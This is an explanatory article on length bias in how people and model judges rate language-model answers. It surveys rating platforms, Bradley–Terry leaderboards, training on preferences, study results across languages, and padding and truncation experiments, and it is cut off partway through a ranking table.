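# Length bias in human ratings of language-model answers, and how to define completeness before reading

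## How people rate answers from language models

Length bias is a preference for longer answers that isn't explained by their value to the asker. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer the same question in thirty words or three hundred, and people who compare their answers often prefer the longer one. Developers use human judgements to train new models, and the same kind of judgements decide which models lead the public rankings. The bias is hard to isolate because a longer answer often does contain more of what the asker wanted, in which case preferring it is reasonable. Judging whether a rater chose well requires knowing what a complete answer to the question would contain.

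Raters are people who score or compare language-model answers. Some are paid specialists, and others are website visitors who vote once or twice. A preference rating is either a rater's judgement of which of two answers is better or a rater's score for a single answer.

### What a rater sees

The best-known place for this kind of rating is Arena, a public website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types any question, the site picks two models to answer it side by side, and the visitor either continues the conversation or votes (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Chatbot Arena*). The four voting options are A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*). The site shows the models' names only after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote cast after seeing the names does not count towards the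 ranking.

Voters get no list of what a good answer should contain. When the site was called LMArena, it told them, "You decide". One practical reason is that Chiang and colleagues thought it difficult to hold so many people to one grading standard. Picking the better of two answers is also easier for a visitor than giving an absolute score.

Other platforms collect ratings differently. The data-labelling company Scale AI interrupts conversations in its own chat application to ask users to compare two answers. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) lists the options as "left preferred", "right preferred", "both good" and "both bad". Users may skip a comparison, but only before they have seen either answer. About 60% of them take part in three comparisons or fewer. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a public site run by the French government, where users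 can react to single messages as well as vote on the whole conversation.

Paid raters usually have more to do. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), fifteen trained annotators read a request and two answers, checked facts where needed, and chose A, B or a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, with a written reason for each choice. Each pair took about 12 minutes. The raters called 42.7% of pairs a tie on relevance, defined as which answer completes the user's request, but only 13.8% a tie on overall quality. So in at least 28.9% of pairs (42.7% minus 13.8%), they judged the answers equal at completing the request and still chose an overall winner. Naturalness may explain many of those choices and length some, but we can't tell from the tie counts alone.

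Raters can also score one answer at a time. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a typical scale from 1 to 5, on which 5 means correct, clear and notably helpful, and 2 means "partially correct but confusing or incomplete". To judge whether an answer is incomplete, the rater has to work out what a complete one would contain. Some developers combine scoring and comparing by asking how much better one answer is, on a scale from A much better to B much better. Anthropic's early work used eight steps, an even number, so that raters could not choose a neutral midpoint. For training, however, the developers kept only which answer the rater preferred.

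There is decent evidence that comparing is the steadier of the two methods. Chen and colleagues studied 1,260,967 Arena votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and it averaged 17.1% over the whole period. The stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024, the year with most of the data. Chen and colleagues assume that each voter has a minimum acceptable quality, rejects both answers if neither meets it, and otherwise picks the better one. They interpret the results as showing that voters became harder to satisfy but kept ranking the models in the same order.

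That stability comes with a loss of information, because a rater can fairly judge A better when both answers are complete, when only A is, or when neither is. The textbook makes a similar point about training data, where the chosen answer is often just the best of those the rater saw and may still be wrong.

### From votes to rankings and training

Modern leaderboards rank models from choices between pairs and not from absolute scores, as *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) notes, and they commonly do so with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It assigns each language model a single number, its strength. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then

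P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Two models of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning a comparison. With a gap of 0.4, the stronger model wins about 60% of the time, because exp(−0.4) is about 0.67 and 1 divided by 1.67 is about 0.60. A gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The probabilities depend only on the gaps, so adding ten to every strength changes none of them, and whoever runs the leaderboard has to set one model's strength to a fixed value. Scale AI sets Meta's Llama 4 Maverick at 1000 and rescales the other strengths to a scale like the one used to rate chess players.

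Gaps in strength also add up. If A is 0.4 stronger than B, and B is 0.4 stronger than C, then A is 0.8 stronger than C and should beat it about 69% of the time, even if no voter has compared them. This is how a site can rank dozens of models on one scale without votes on every pair.

A program fits the formula to the votes by finding the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. With only two models and 60 votes out of 100 for A, the best-fitting gap is the logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41. Because the votes are a sample, each strength has a margin of error. Chiang and colleagues therefore rank a model by counting the others whose whole margin lies above its own and adding one. Models can tie under this kind of rule, and four shared third place on Scale AI's September 2025 leaderboard.

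The formula doesn't account for why raters chose an answer. Suppose two models give equally good answers, but one is wordier, and raters pick its answers 60% of the time. Its score will be about 0.4 higher, the same gap as if raters had picked its answers that often because they were better.

Developers train models on the same kind of verdict. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first use the Bradley–Terry formula to fit a reward model, a program that scores answers, so that the answers raters preferred score higher. They then adjust the language model towards answers with high scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the other common method, also learns from pairwise choices, as *Users as Annotators* (2025) explains, but without a separate reward model. Through either method, the model can pick up a habit that many raters share.

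*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined how training on human ratings affects answer length. In one dataset, raters had preferred the longer answer in 55.7% of pairs, a slight preference. After training on those ratings, the model's average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words). The paper attributes most of the growth to the reward model, which learns to predict raters' choices, because its scores followed length much more closely than those choices had. The increase is therefore a poor measure of how much people like length, but it shows that a slight preference in the ratings can lead to much longer answers.

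### One question and three answers

Suppose someone asks: "At what temperature does water boil at sea level, and why is it lower on a mountain?"

A good answer has three required elements: water boils at 100 °C at sea level, air pressure is lower at higher altitudes, and water boils when its vapour pressure (the pressure of the vapour it gives off) equals the pressure around it. If any of these is missing, part of this asker's question remains open. The condition about vapour pressure is the easiest to miss, but without it the answer doesn't connect thin mountain air to boiling. The fact that food takes longer to cook at high altitude is a useful element, but an answer is complete without it.

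Here is a short answer of 35 words with all three required elements:

> Water boils at 100 °C at sea level. It boils when its vapour pressure equals the surrounding pressure. Air pressure is lower on a mountain, so the water reaches that point at a lower temperature.

Two long answers have 900 non-space characters each, between five and six times as many as the short answer's 161.

The long incomplete answer gives the boiling point, mentions that air pressure falls with height, and adds that pasta and potatoes need more time in the mountains. It then discusses the Celsius scale and Anders Celsius, who in 1742 proposed a version on which water boiled at 0 and froze at 100. All of this is true, but the answer never explains why lower pressure makes water boil sooner.

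The long complete answer includes the same point about cooking and all three required elements. Its remaining length comes from a slower explanation, with a few sentences on how vapour pressure rises as water heats up.

| | Short answer | Long incomplete answer | Long complete answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-space characters | 161 | 900 | 900 |
| 100 °C at sea level | yes | yes | yes |
| Air pressure is lower higher up | yes | yes | yes |
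| Water boils when vapour pressure equals surrounding pressure | yes | no | yes |
| Food takes longer to cook (useful) | no | yes | yes |
| History of the Celsius scale | no | yes | no |

It is realistic to assume that raters hurry. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), raters compared pairs of stories of roughly 500 words each on six qualities, and their median time per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. To read both stories in 108 seconds, a rater would have to read more than 500 words a minute, with no time left for the six judgements. Raters also reread answers fairly rarely. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded the order in which raters read, and they went back to the answer they ended up choosing in 38.4% of cases and to the one they rejected in 25.4%.

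The short answer and the long incomplete one both give 100 °C and mention the lower air pressure, so a quick reader finds the expected words in each. Anyone can see at a glance that the second is longer, but to see what it lacks, a rater has to know already that the explanation needs another step, or stop and notice that it does not follow. The choice between the short answer and the long complete one is less clear-cut, since an asker who cooks at altitude might well want the extra point. Length does not help a rater choose between the two long answers, so that pair is a useful check on whether raters notice the missing step at all.

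### Length effect, length bias and model judges

The length effect is the tendency for longer answers to get higher ratings, whatever the cause. It appears in scores as well as in choices. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), where raters did both, longer responses predicted higher scores. Length bias is the part of the length effect that isn't explained by anything of value to the asker. Raters who choose the long incomplete answer because it looks thorough add to both, while raters who choose the long complete answer over the short one because the asker would want to know about cooking add only to the length effect.

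Vote counts measure the length effect fairly directly, but it is much harder to tell how much of that effect is length bias. Scale AI tries a statistical correction, adding a term for the difference in length to the Bradley–Terry formula. With only that term added, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to fourth, and Scale AI concludes that the model's first place was partly due to a user bias for longer responses. That may be so, but the term also adjusts for anything that goes along with length, including extra content that users had good reason to want.

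*JudgmentBench* (2026) ran into the same difficulty when it had people compare outputs constructed at different levels of quality. The longer output was also the better one in 99.3% of the comparisons, so a preference for length looked the same as a preference for quality. The study then reversed which output was longer and asked returning raters to judge again. It still does not claim to have separated length bias from real quality, because the longer texts may contain more useful analysis and producing a text to a set word count can change more than its length.

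Much of the published work on length concerns model judges, which are language models used in place of human raters. Their low cost is much of their appeal. The textbook on human feedback puts a single human preference at about a dollar or more as of 2026, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and a model judge's verdict at less than a cent. But when Mikhailov and colleagues gave twelve model judges the same pairs of answers that their human raters had assessed, ten of the twelve favoured the longer answer more often than the humans did. A length effect measured on model judges may therefore be larger than the effect in people.

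## How often raters choose the longer answer

In most published data, raters choose the longer of two answers more than half the time, but the size of the preference varies widely. Raters who compared short answers from a single small model showed no measurable preference. In a study of seven languages, raters favoured the longer answer in about 87% of the Hindi comparisons. These figures measure the length effect, which includes cases where raters had good reason to choose the longer answer.

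### Everyday chat with large gaps in length

Some of the largest recent figures come from users of Scale AI's chat application. They chose an answer 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer, and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. In English, 2,000 tokens are roughly 1,500 words, or several pages.

The two figures don't add up to 100% because Scale AI counts ties separately. If the longer answer's side of the screen makes no difference, about 13% of these comparisons were ties, and the longer answer scored 73.5% when each tie is counted as half a win.

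In September 2025, the top model on the company's leaderboard, GPT-5 Chat, had 1112.6 points and the bottom one, o4-mini, had 993.1. On the leaderboard's chess-style scale, that 119.5-point lead gives GPT-5 Chat an expected score of about 67% against o4-mini, again counting a tie as half a win. A 2,000-token advantage in length went with a higher score, 73.5%. The comparison is rough because the leaderboard scores include a correction for style and the 73.5% does not.

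These data are observational, with no lengths assigned to the answers, so models that write more may just be better. Preference still rises with length after Scale AI's statistical correction for differences in the models' strength, but that correction can't separate length from useful extra content. A very short answer may also be a refusal or an unfinished attempt, which users would reject at any length.

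Users also preferred answers that took longer to load. Both answers appear on the screen as the models write them, so users can see which one is taking longer. Scale AI guesses that users associate the wait with more careful work. When the company corrected for loading time alone, Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking, which reasons at length before answering, fell from second place to seventh. Scale AI accepts that some factor it did not measure could explain these correlations.

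Scale AI has a commercial interest in this area because it supplies data to outside parties, though it holds back data similar to the leaderboard's for 60 days. Its technical report doesn't give the total number of comparisons, so readers can't calculate a margin of error for the 20% and the 67%.

### Seven languages and a high figure for Hindi

Mikhailov and colleagues' trained raters compared answers much closer in length, with an average difference of 91 words. They still favoured the longer answer in 67.8% of comparisons on overall quality, averaged over seven languages. The share was 65.4% on relevance, 59.4% on naturalness, 57.2% on truthfulness and 51.0% on safety.

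Mikhailov and colleagues adjust these shares for ties, which pulls them towards 50%. Raters called a tie in 94.6% of their safety judgements, so the safety figure could hardly have landed anywhere else. Relevance and overall quality are more informative, and on both of them the languages differ a lot:

| Language | Average difference in length (words) | Longer answer preferred on relevance | Longer answer preferred on overall quality |
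|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 91.1 | 85.6% | 86.7% |
| French | 92.5 | 78.8% | 78.0% |
| Urdu | 104.3 | 68.3% | 68.5% |
| Yoruba | 78.4 | 57.6% | 63.9% |
| English | 84.7 | 58.6% | 60.9% |
| Spanish | 110.1 | 52.9% | 58.4% |
| Norwegian | 122.6 | 55.9% | 58.3% |

The size of the length gap does not explain this ordering. Norwegian had the largest average gap but the weakest preference on overall quality, while Hindi had the strongest preference with a fairly typical gap.

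Some of the spread comes from how often raters called ties. On overall quality, the Hindi raters called ties in 2.0% of comparisons and the Urdu raters in 33.5%. If the table counts a tie as half a preference for each answer, the longer answer won about 87% of the comparisons that had a winner in Hindi and 78% in Urdu, a gap half as large as the one in the table.

The Hindi figures don't establish that Hindi speakers like long answers. They rest on 20 questions and 200 comparisons, and one person judged each pair before a colleague reviewed the work. With fifteen raters for all seven languages, the taste of one or two people could change a language's figure considerably. Differences between the models could also affect the result. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the longest Hindi answers, averaging 298 words, while two of the other four models averaged 125 or fewer. If GPT-4o-mini also wrote better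 Hindi, raters who chose it for that reason would appear to be choosing length. It wrote the longest Norwegian answers as well, so this explanation works only if its advantage in quality was larger in Hindi. Mikhailov and colleagues warn against attributing the differences to language alone.

Raters of English answers showed a moderate preference for the longer answer, choosing it about 60% of the time. The English figures are probably the most stable because they are based on 1,242 comparisons, more than half of the total.

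### A preference that weakened for the longest answers

*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study in India, found a similar moderate preference for longer answers and, unlike the work above, traced how it changed with the difference in length between answers. It tested 30 models in ten Indian languages. Native speakers wrote 20 questions for each language, half on local culture and half on health and finance, such as how a debit card differs from a credit card.

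The raters worked for Karya, a data company that recruits across India with a focus on rural and marginalised communities. Most had never worked with a language model's answers. They compared answers on a smartphone, chose one or called a tie, and recorded a spoken reason. Three people judged each of the 21,690 pairs, and the majority decided. To check consistency, Watts and colleagues showed 10% of the pairs a second time with the order reversed, and the verdict stayed the same in over 90% of cases.

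Raters chose the longer answer slightly more often than chance. The preference grew with the difference in length up to 100 words, then weakened. When the answers differed by 40 to 100 words, a GPT-4 judge favoured the longer one in about 60% of the same pairs, and the human raters favoured it slightly more often.

Watts and colleagues limited answers to 300 words, and they suspect that many of the longest contained gibberish because the models were poor at these languages. If so, raters didn't choose length regardless of content, and they noticed when the extra text was obviously worthless. The decline above 100 words may therefore be consistent with Scale AI's figures for much larger gaps, because by 2025 leading models could write several pages without lapsing into nonsense, and their longer answers had fewer visible faults.

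### A short correct answer against a long wrong one

In all of these data, the models determined how long the answers were. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, controlled length and tested it directly against correctness. They had GPT-4 write twelve answers to each of 40 questions that need no special knowledge, such as how to deal with stress. The twelve comprised six kinds of answer, each in a version of about 100 words and one of about 50.

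One kind of answer was correct and well written. Three others contained factual errors, with one minor error in the first, about three minor errors in the second and about three major errors in the third. A minor error was typically an invented name or a wrong number, and a major error was a false claim or bad advice. One answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress, along with "Floga", an invented combination of flute-playing and yoga. The last two kinds imitated the writing of English learners, one with spelling mistakes and the other with grammatical ones. GPT-4 sometimes left out the errors it was supposed to include, so Wu and Aji read every answer and edited those that didn't fit.

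Twelve answers make 66 pairs. With both orders and 40 questions, that came to 5,280 comparisons. Wu and Aji recruited 377 crowd workers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and accepted only people with a long record of approved work. The workers could not submit a choice until 20 seconds had passed. A second group of 20 people, whom Wu and Aji call experts because each had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged a sample of 200 comparisons. Wu and Aji then turned the choices into ratings on the chess scale, with 1000 as the starting point:

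| Kind of answer | Crowd, about 100 words | Crowd, about 50 words | Experts, about 100 words | Experts, about 50 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 970 | 1162 | 1029 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1002 | 1137 | 964 |
| About three minor errors | 1032 | 952 | 1024 | 873 |
| About three major errors | 1025 | 937 | 892 | 832 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1041 | 941 | 1138 | 986 |
| Grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 921 | 1108 | 855 |

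Both groups rated the longer version higher in every row. Among the crowd workers, halving the length of a correct answer lowered its rating by 121 points, while adding three major errors at full length lowered it by only 66. They rated the long answer with major errors 55 points above the short correct one, which corresponds to an expected score of 58% in a direct comparison.

The experts reversed that order, rating the short correct answer 137 points above the long one with major errors, an expected score of 69%. But they were no more tolerant of short answers than the crowd. Halving a correct answer lowered their rating of it by 133 points, about the same as with the crowd workers, and they even rated the long answer with grammatical mistakes above the short correct one. They differed from the crowd in their larger penalty for major errors, 270 points. Wu and Aji still describe the experts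 as the least biased towards length, based on how often they chose the longer answer. The expert ratings come from only 200 comparisons, so small differences in the table mean little.

The results are strong evidence that crowd workers can prefer a longer answer that is plainly worse. They are weaker evidence about the effect of length among correct answers, because a 50-word answer may leave out something useful. Wu and Aji also expected some preference for longer answers because the scoring criteria included level of detail. The choices were noisy too, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.08 between the crowd and the experts, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

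### Weak and missing effects

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found no preference for length when people compared pairs of answers. The preferred and rejected answers had about the same average length and number of different words. All the answers came from Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023, with a limit of 128 tokens each.

Comparing averages is not a very sensitive test, however. Suppose the two answers in every pair differ by 20 words and raters choose the longer one 55% of the time. The chosen answers will then be only two words longer on average than the rejected ones, because 0.55 × 20 − 0.45 × 20 = 2. If the longer answer wins a share p of comparisons and the gap is always d words, the average difference is

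(2p − 1) × d

When answers are short, d is small, so a study could easily miss a modest preference for longer answers. Bansal and colleagues' result is good evidence against a strong preference among short answers from one model, but it is compatible with a slight one, such as the 55.7% that Singhal and colleagues reported for one dataset.

Bansal and colleagues also had people score answers one at a time, from 1 to 7, and checked whether the scores implied the same winner as the direct comparisons. The two methods disagreed in 58% of cases. Some of the disagreement arose because two answers with the same score counted as equal, so any winner in the direct comparison counted as a disagreement. But after reading individual cases, Bansal and colleagues concluded that people gave higher scores to denser answers and paid more attention to accuracy when they compared two side by side. This would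 fit with *Same Words, Different Judgments*, where longer answers predicted higher scores, but the link is only suggestive because a dense answer contains more information and isn't necessarily longer.

*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) is the largest collection of votes, with 1.3 million human preferences on questions that call for an explanation, but it doesn't report how often people preferred the longer answer. Most of the raw material comes from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where people vote on answers that other users wrote. For these sites, the paper uses a dataset that treats one answer as preferred to another if it appeared later and still ended up with a higher score.

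Jahan and colleagues tested how well scores on nine qualities predicted people's choices in a sample of 5,074 pairs. Coherence had the largest weight, at 0.59, followed by completeness at 0.41. Conciseness had a smaller positive weight of 0.17, and relevance had a negative one of −0.31. They suggest that very detailed answers may have scored well on relevance without being chosen. If that's right, it is evidence against the idea that people simply prefer longer answers, but a negative weight can also arise when two of the scores overlap. Length was not one of the nine qualities, and language models produced the completeness scores, so the weight on completeness may partly reflect length.

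They also found that GPT-4o disagreed with people on 419 pairs in the test data. In 248 of these, GPT-4o chose the longer answer and people chose the shorter, and in the other 171 the reverse was true. GPT-4o therefore chose the longer answer 77 more times than people did, but these counts don't show how often people chose it. In PRIMEAPE, the study by Mikhailov and colleagues, model judges chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons and people in 60.2%, averaged over all languages and criteria. On overall quality, judges and people chose the longer answer almost equally often when the lengths differed by less than a quarter, but judges chose it 9.1 percentage points more often when one answer was at least twice as long as the other. Watts and colleagues found that people preferred longer answers slightly more than GPT-4 did, so it isn't safe to assume that model judges always exaggerate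 the human preference.

### Why the figures differ

The range of answer lengths probably explains part of the spread. Raters have little chance to show a preference for length when every answer fits within 128 tokens, and much more when one answer is 2,000 tokens longer than the other. In PARIKSHA, the same raters preferred the longer answer more strongly as the gap widened, up to about 100 words. But length alone can't explain why raters showed a weaker preference for longer answers in Norwegian than in Hindi, even though the gap was larger in Norwegian.

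The content of the extra text probably matters at least as much. Raters' preference for longer answers should be stronger when the wordiest models are also the best, and weaker when long answers become incoherent, as Watts and colleagues suspect theirs did. Bansal and colleagues may have found no such preference partly because Alpaca-7B wrote all the answers in their study, so the longer answers could not come from a better model.

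The type of question should also matter, because some questions leave little to add once answered. Scale AI's users mostly asked conversational questions. Coding made up 12.4% of prompts and reasoning tasks 4.0%, and the company's win rates for longer answers pool all of them. PARIKSHA's questions about health, money and local customs invited explanation, as did Wu and Aji's. A preference for longer answers to such questions may not carry over to requests for a date or a name.

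What raters are asked to judge also affects their choices. Bansal and colleagues told theirs to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness, none of which obviously favours a longer answer. Wu and Aji's criteria included "level of detail", which does favour one. But splitting the judgement into parts is not enough by itself to change how people choose. When Wu and Aji asked for separate verdicts on accuracy, helpfulness and language, GPT-4 became much better at penalising factual errors, but the crowd workers did not improve significantly.

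It is less clear how much the length effect depends on who the raters are. Wu and Aji's two groups differed mainly in how they treated errors. Education doesn't seem to remove the effect, since 88.6% of Scale AI's users had a degree or were studying for one. A slow, careful procedure doesn't remove it either. The trained raters in PRIMEAPE still favoured the longer answer more often than the shorter one, though the longer answers in that study may often have been better.

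Formatting complicates most of these comparisons. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues report in *From Lists to Emojis* that human evaluators strongly favour lists, bold text, links and emojis, and a long answer has more room for all of them. Scale AI also corrects for formatting, and Arena's ranking shifted noticeably when it controlled for length and style together. The preference rates from PRIMEAPE and PARIKSHA have no such correction, so some of their apparent preference for length may be a preference for answers that are easier to scan.

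## When choosing the longer answer is a mistake

A claim of length bias is a claim about cause. It means that a rater chose an answer because it was longer, and would have chosen differently if the same content had come in fewer words. Researchers can test this by lengthening an answer without adding anything the asker values, then asking raters to compare the two versions. If each tie counts as half a preference for either version, the bias is

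P(rater prefers the longer version, content held fixed) − 0.5

A rater who ignores length scores zero. A sensible rater might score below zero, because padding takes time to read.

A biased rater can still make a good choice. Someone who picks the long complete answer about boiling water only because it looks thorough has chosen a good answer for a bad reason. A rater can also make a mistake without being influenced by length, such as choosing the long incomplete answer over the short one after failing to notice that the long one never mentions vapour pressure.

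### From a tendency to a bias

The usual argument for calling the length effect a bias has three steps:

1. Raters choose longer answers more often than shorter ones.
2. The extra text often adds nothing the asker needs.
3. So part of the preference follows length itself.

Step 1 is true of most published data, though the preference is sometimes too weak to detect. Step 2 is plausible but much less well measured, because a vote count doesn't record whether the extra text was useful.

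Even if both are true, step 3 doesn't follow. Suppose raters choose the longer answer in 60 of 100 pairs, and the extra text is useful in 50 pairs and padding in the other 50. They might have chosen the longer answer 30 times in each group, which would mean they favour padding. But they could also have reached 60 by choosing it 40 times when the extra text was useful and 20 times when it was padding, which would mean they mostly rejected padding. To tell these cases apart, we need to know what the extra text contained.

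### Longer answers usually contain more

The main objection to the argument is that people may prefer longer answers for their content. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) developed this idea in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, using GPT-4 as a judge. They assume that the quality a judge sees in an answer depends on the sum of two parts, desirability and information mass. Desirability is the probability that the judge accepts the answer. It depends on qualities such as correctness and consistency, not on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which tends to grow with length. They estimate it with conditional entropy, which is roughly how much of the answer a reader could not have predicted from the question.

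The test of this split compared GPT-4's ordinary answers with its answers to the same questions under different instructions. A win rate of 50% would mean the instructions made no difference. Pasting the same answer three times made it longer without adding information, and its win rate fell below 50%. Answers that were illogical, contradictory or full of unrelated detail also lost more often than they won, although their information mass was similar to that of the ordinary answers. When GPT-4 wrote more detailed answers, with no instruction that would make them less desirable, they won 65.8% of comparisons, while concise answers won 16.0%.

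This is fairly good evidence that GPT-4 did not reward length alone, since it would otherwise have preferred the tripled answer. It doesn't show that GPT-4 was right to prefer the detailed answers. The history of the Celsius scale adds to an answer's information mass whether or not the asker wants it. The split helps explain how length affects a verdict, but a judge can be swayed by information that is useless to the asker.

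Hu and colleagues also asked people to compare GPT-4's answers, first with the usual reference answers, which averaged 363 words, and then with references of similar length. The last row of the table is for answers written under an instruction to be detailed, relevant and logical.

| GPT-4's instructions | Human win rate against the usual reference | Human win rate against a reference of similar length |
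|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 29.6% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 56.0% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 58.9% |

Matching the lengths helped the concise answers and hurt the detailed ones, so people were responding to length or to something that comes with it. The comparison can't show which, because a shorter reference usually also contains less information. The matching was also loose. Hu and colleagues sorted references into 200-word bands, so a 60-word answer could still be compared with a 180-word one. This may partly explain why the concise answers kept losing.

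### Some questions need longer answers

The value of extra information depends on the question. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes length-sensitive questions, where people usually want a longer and more detailed answer, from length-neutral ones, where they want a direct answer. Its length-sensitive example is "Explain to me like I'm five", and its length-neutral example asks what gives garlic and other non-pepper foods their spice. A preference for longer answers is easier to justify for the first example than for the second.

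Hu and colleagues give an example in which the task was to decide whether a tweet was offensive. One answer was more than 500 words long, and the extra text added little that the asker needed, as step 2 of the argument supposes. GPT-4 chose it over a much shorter reference answer, but the human raters chose the short one.

The distinction is useful, but Bu and colleagues' method of applying it is circular. For their tests, they sorted pairs into the two groups by comparing the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers. Suppose raters wrongly chose a rambling answer about garlic because it looked thorough. That pair would presumably count as length-sensitive, and the raters' error would be treated as evidence that the question needed a long answer. To avoid this, someone has to classify the question without knowing which answer raters chose.

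### Adding padding and removing content

A better test changes the answers deliberately. In an expansion pair, one version is longer but has no new content. In a truncation pair, one version is shorter because the researcher has cut content out. If a rater sees both kinds of pair, the combination of choices shows what the rater is responding to:

| What the rater responds to | Choice in an expansion pair | Choice in a truncation pair |
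|---|---|---|
| Length alone | The longer version | The longer version |
| Content alone | Tie, or the shorter version | The longer version |
| Brevity alone | The shorter version | The shorter version |
| Neither | No consistent choice | No consistent choice |

Expansion pairs distinguish raters who prefer longer answers from those who judge by content. But a rater who prefers short answers would also look like a careful reader on these pairs, so truncation pairs are needed too.

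*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used this design with five model judges, so its results illustrate the method but are not evidence about people. Each of the 50 expansion pairs matched an answer with a version that Gemini 2.5 Flash had made about 2.8 times as long without adding new facts. Each of the 25 truncation pairs matched a full answer with a copy cut at a sentence boundary to about 40% of its length. The paper's bias score for expansion pairs is the share of verdicts for the longer version minus the share for the shorter one, which is twice the measure defined above. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24, while GPT-4o scored −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12. All five chose the uncut answer in at least 88% of the truncation pairs.

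So three of the judges preferred padded text, although all five could usually recognise the fuller answer when content was missing. Claude's apparent preference for brevity is less certain. With 50 pairs and no ties, the margin of error would be about 0.28 on this scale, more than twice Claude's score. The truncation pairs also have a weakness, because a judge could reject an answer that stops after 40% of its text for looking unfinished, without working out what was missing.

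### The same test with people

The closest human version is in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4o answered 100 one-sentence questions that people had asked on Chatbot Arena. It then rewrote each answer to be longer without changing anything else, and rewrote the longer version to be shorter under the same restriction. Raters compared the two rewritten versions, so any quirks from rewriting should have affected both.

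The raters were fluent English speakers in the United States and Britain, recruited through the research platform Prolific, who had passed its test for AI-related work. Three raters judged each pair. They could call a tie, and each had to give a written reason. The majority chose the longer version in 33.7% of cases, compared with an average of 60.1% for reward models.

After removing ties and three-way splits, Bharadwaj and colleagues had 89 pairs left, and raters preferred the longer version in 30 of them (33.7%). The margin of error runs from about 24% to 44%, so the preference for the shorter version is unlikely to be chance, and these raters, at least, seem to have disliked padding. If the other 11 pairs count as ties, the bias on the measure defined above is about −0.15.

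The raters agreed much less about individual pairs. The published agreement rate of 71.9% implies that all three raters made the same choice in only 14 of the 89 pairs, or 16%. People choosing at random would have been unanimous in between 14% and 25% of pairs, depending on how the researchers handled individual votes for a tie. The result is therefore decent evidence of an average tendency but weak evidence of which version was better in any one pair.

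Raters may also have disliked the writing more than the length. In a sample pair about exercise, the short version says that exercise strengthens muscles, while the long one uses the phrase "muscular fortification through resistance training". The long version also adds a recommendation to get at least 30 minutes of activity a day, so GPT-4o evidently didn't always keep everything else the same.

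Taken at face value, the result counts against the idea that people simply like more words, but it doesn't rule out length bias in ordinary ratings. The two versions in each pair said nearly the same thing, which made padding easy to spot, and Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that isolating a feature makes it more noticeable. Raters also knew they had to justify their choice. Comparing two answers with different content is harder, and raters may then rely on length as a sign of completeness.

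Some evidence suggests that raters go wrong in those harder cases. Wu and Aji's crowd workers rated long answers with major errors above short correct ones, although the short answers may have left out useful detail. Bharadwaj and colleagues had no truncation pairs, so we don't know how well their raters would have noticed missing content. Hu and colleagues' concise answers are a partial substitute, since GPT-4 had to leave things out to write them. People chose them only 10.8% of the time against the usual reference. Together, the two studies suggest that people strongly dislike a loss of content and, if anything, slightly dislike padding. The comparison is loose because the questions and raters differed. Whether people were right to reject the concise answers depends on whether those answers contained all the required elements.

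### Correcting for length after the vote

Leaderboards cannot run a controlled test on every pair of answers, so some of them adjust the votes statistically. In 2024, LMSYS, the research group behind Chatbot Arena, introduced a correction that it called style control. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* explains how it works. The method adds the difference in length to the Bradley–Terry formula, along with differences in the number of headings, lists and pieces of bold text. With length alone, the formula becomes

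P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b + c × z)))

Here a and b are the strengths of the two models, c is the effect of length, and z is a normalised version of

(L_A − L_B) / (L_A + L_B)

where L_A and L_B are the lengths of the two answers in tokens. Dividing by the total makes the difference relative. An extra 20 tokens hardly matter when the answers have 500 and 520 tokens, where the ratio is 0.02, but the ratio is 0.33 when they have 20 and 40.

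The program estimates c and the models' strengths together from the votes. LMSYS found c to be 0.267 when it controlled for length alone and 0.249 when it also controlled for formatting. LMSYS doesn't state the unit of the normalised difference. Suppose two models are equally strong. If one unit is a standard deviation, the usual choice, a coefficient of 0.249 raises the longer answer's chance of winning from 50% to 56.2% when the difference in length is one standard deviation. If LMSYS left the ratio on its original scale, an answer twice as long as the other would win only 52.1% of the time. Either way, the average effect is modest for a typical difference in length.

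It was large enough to change the ranking, however. These are some of the overall positions from 2024, before and after the corrections:

| Model | No correction | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
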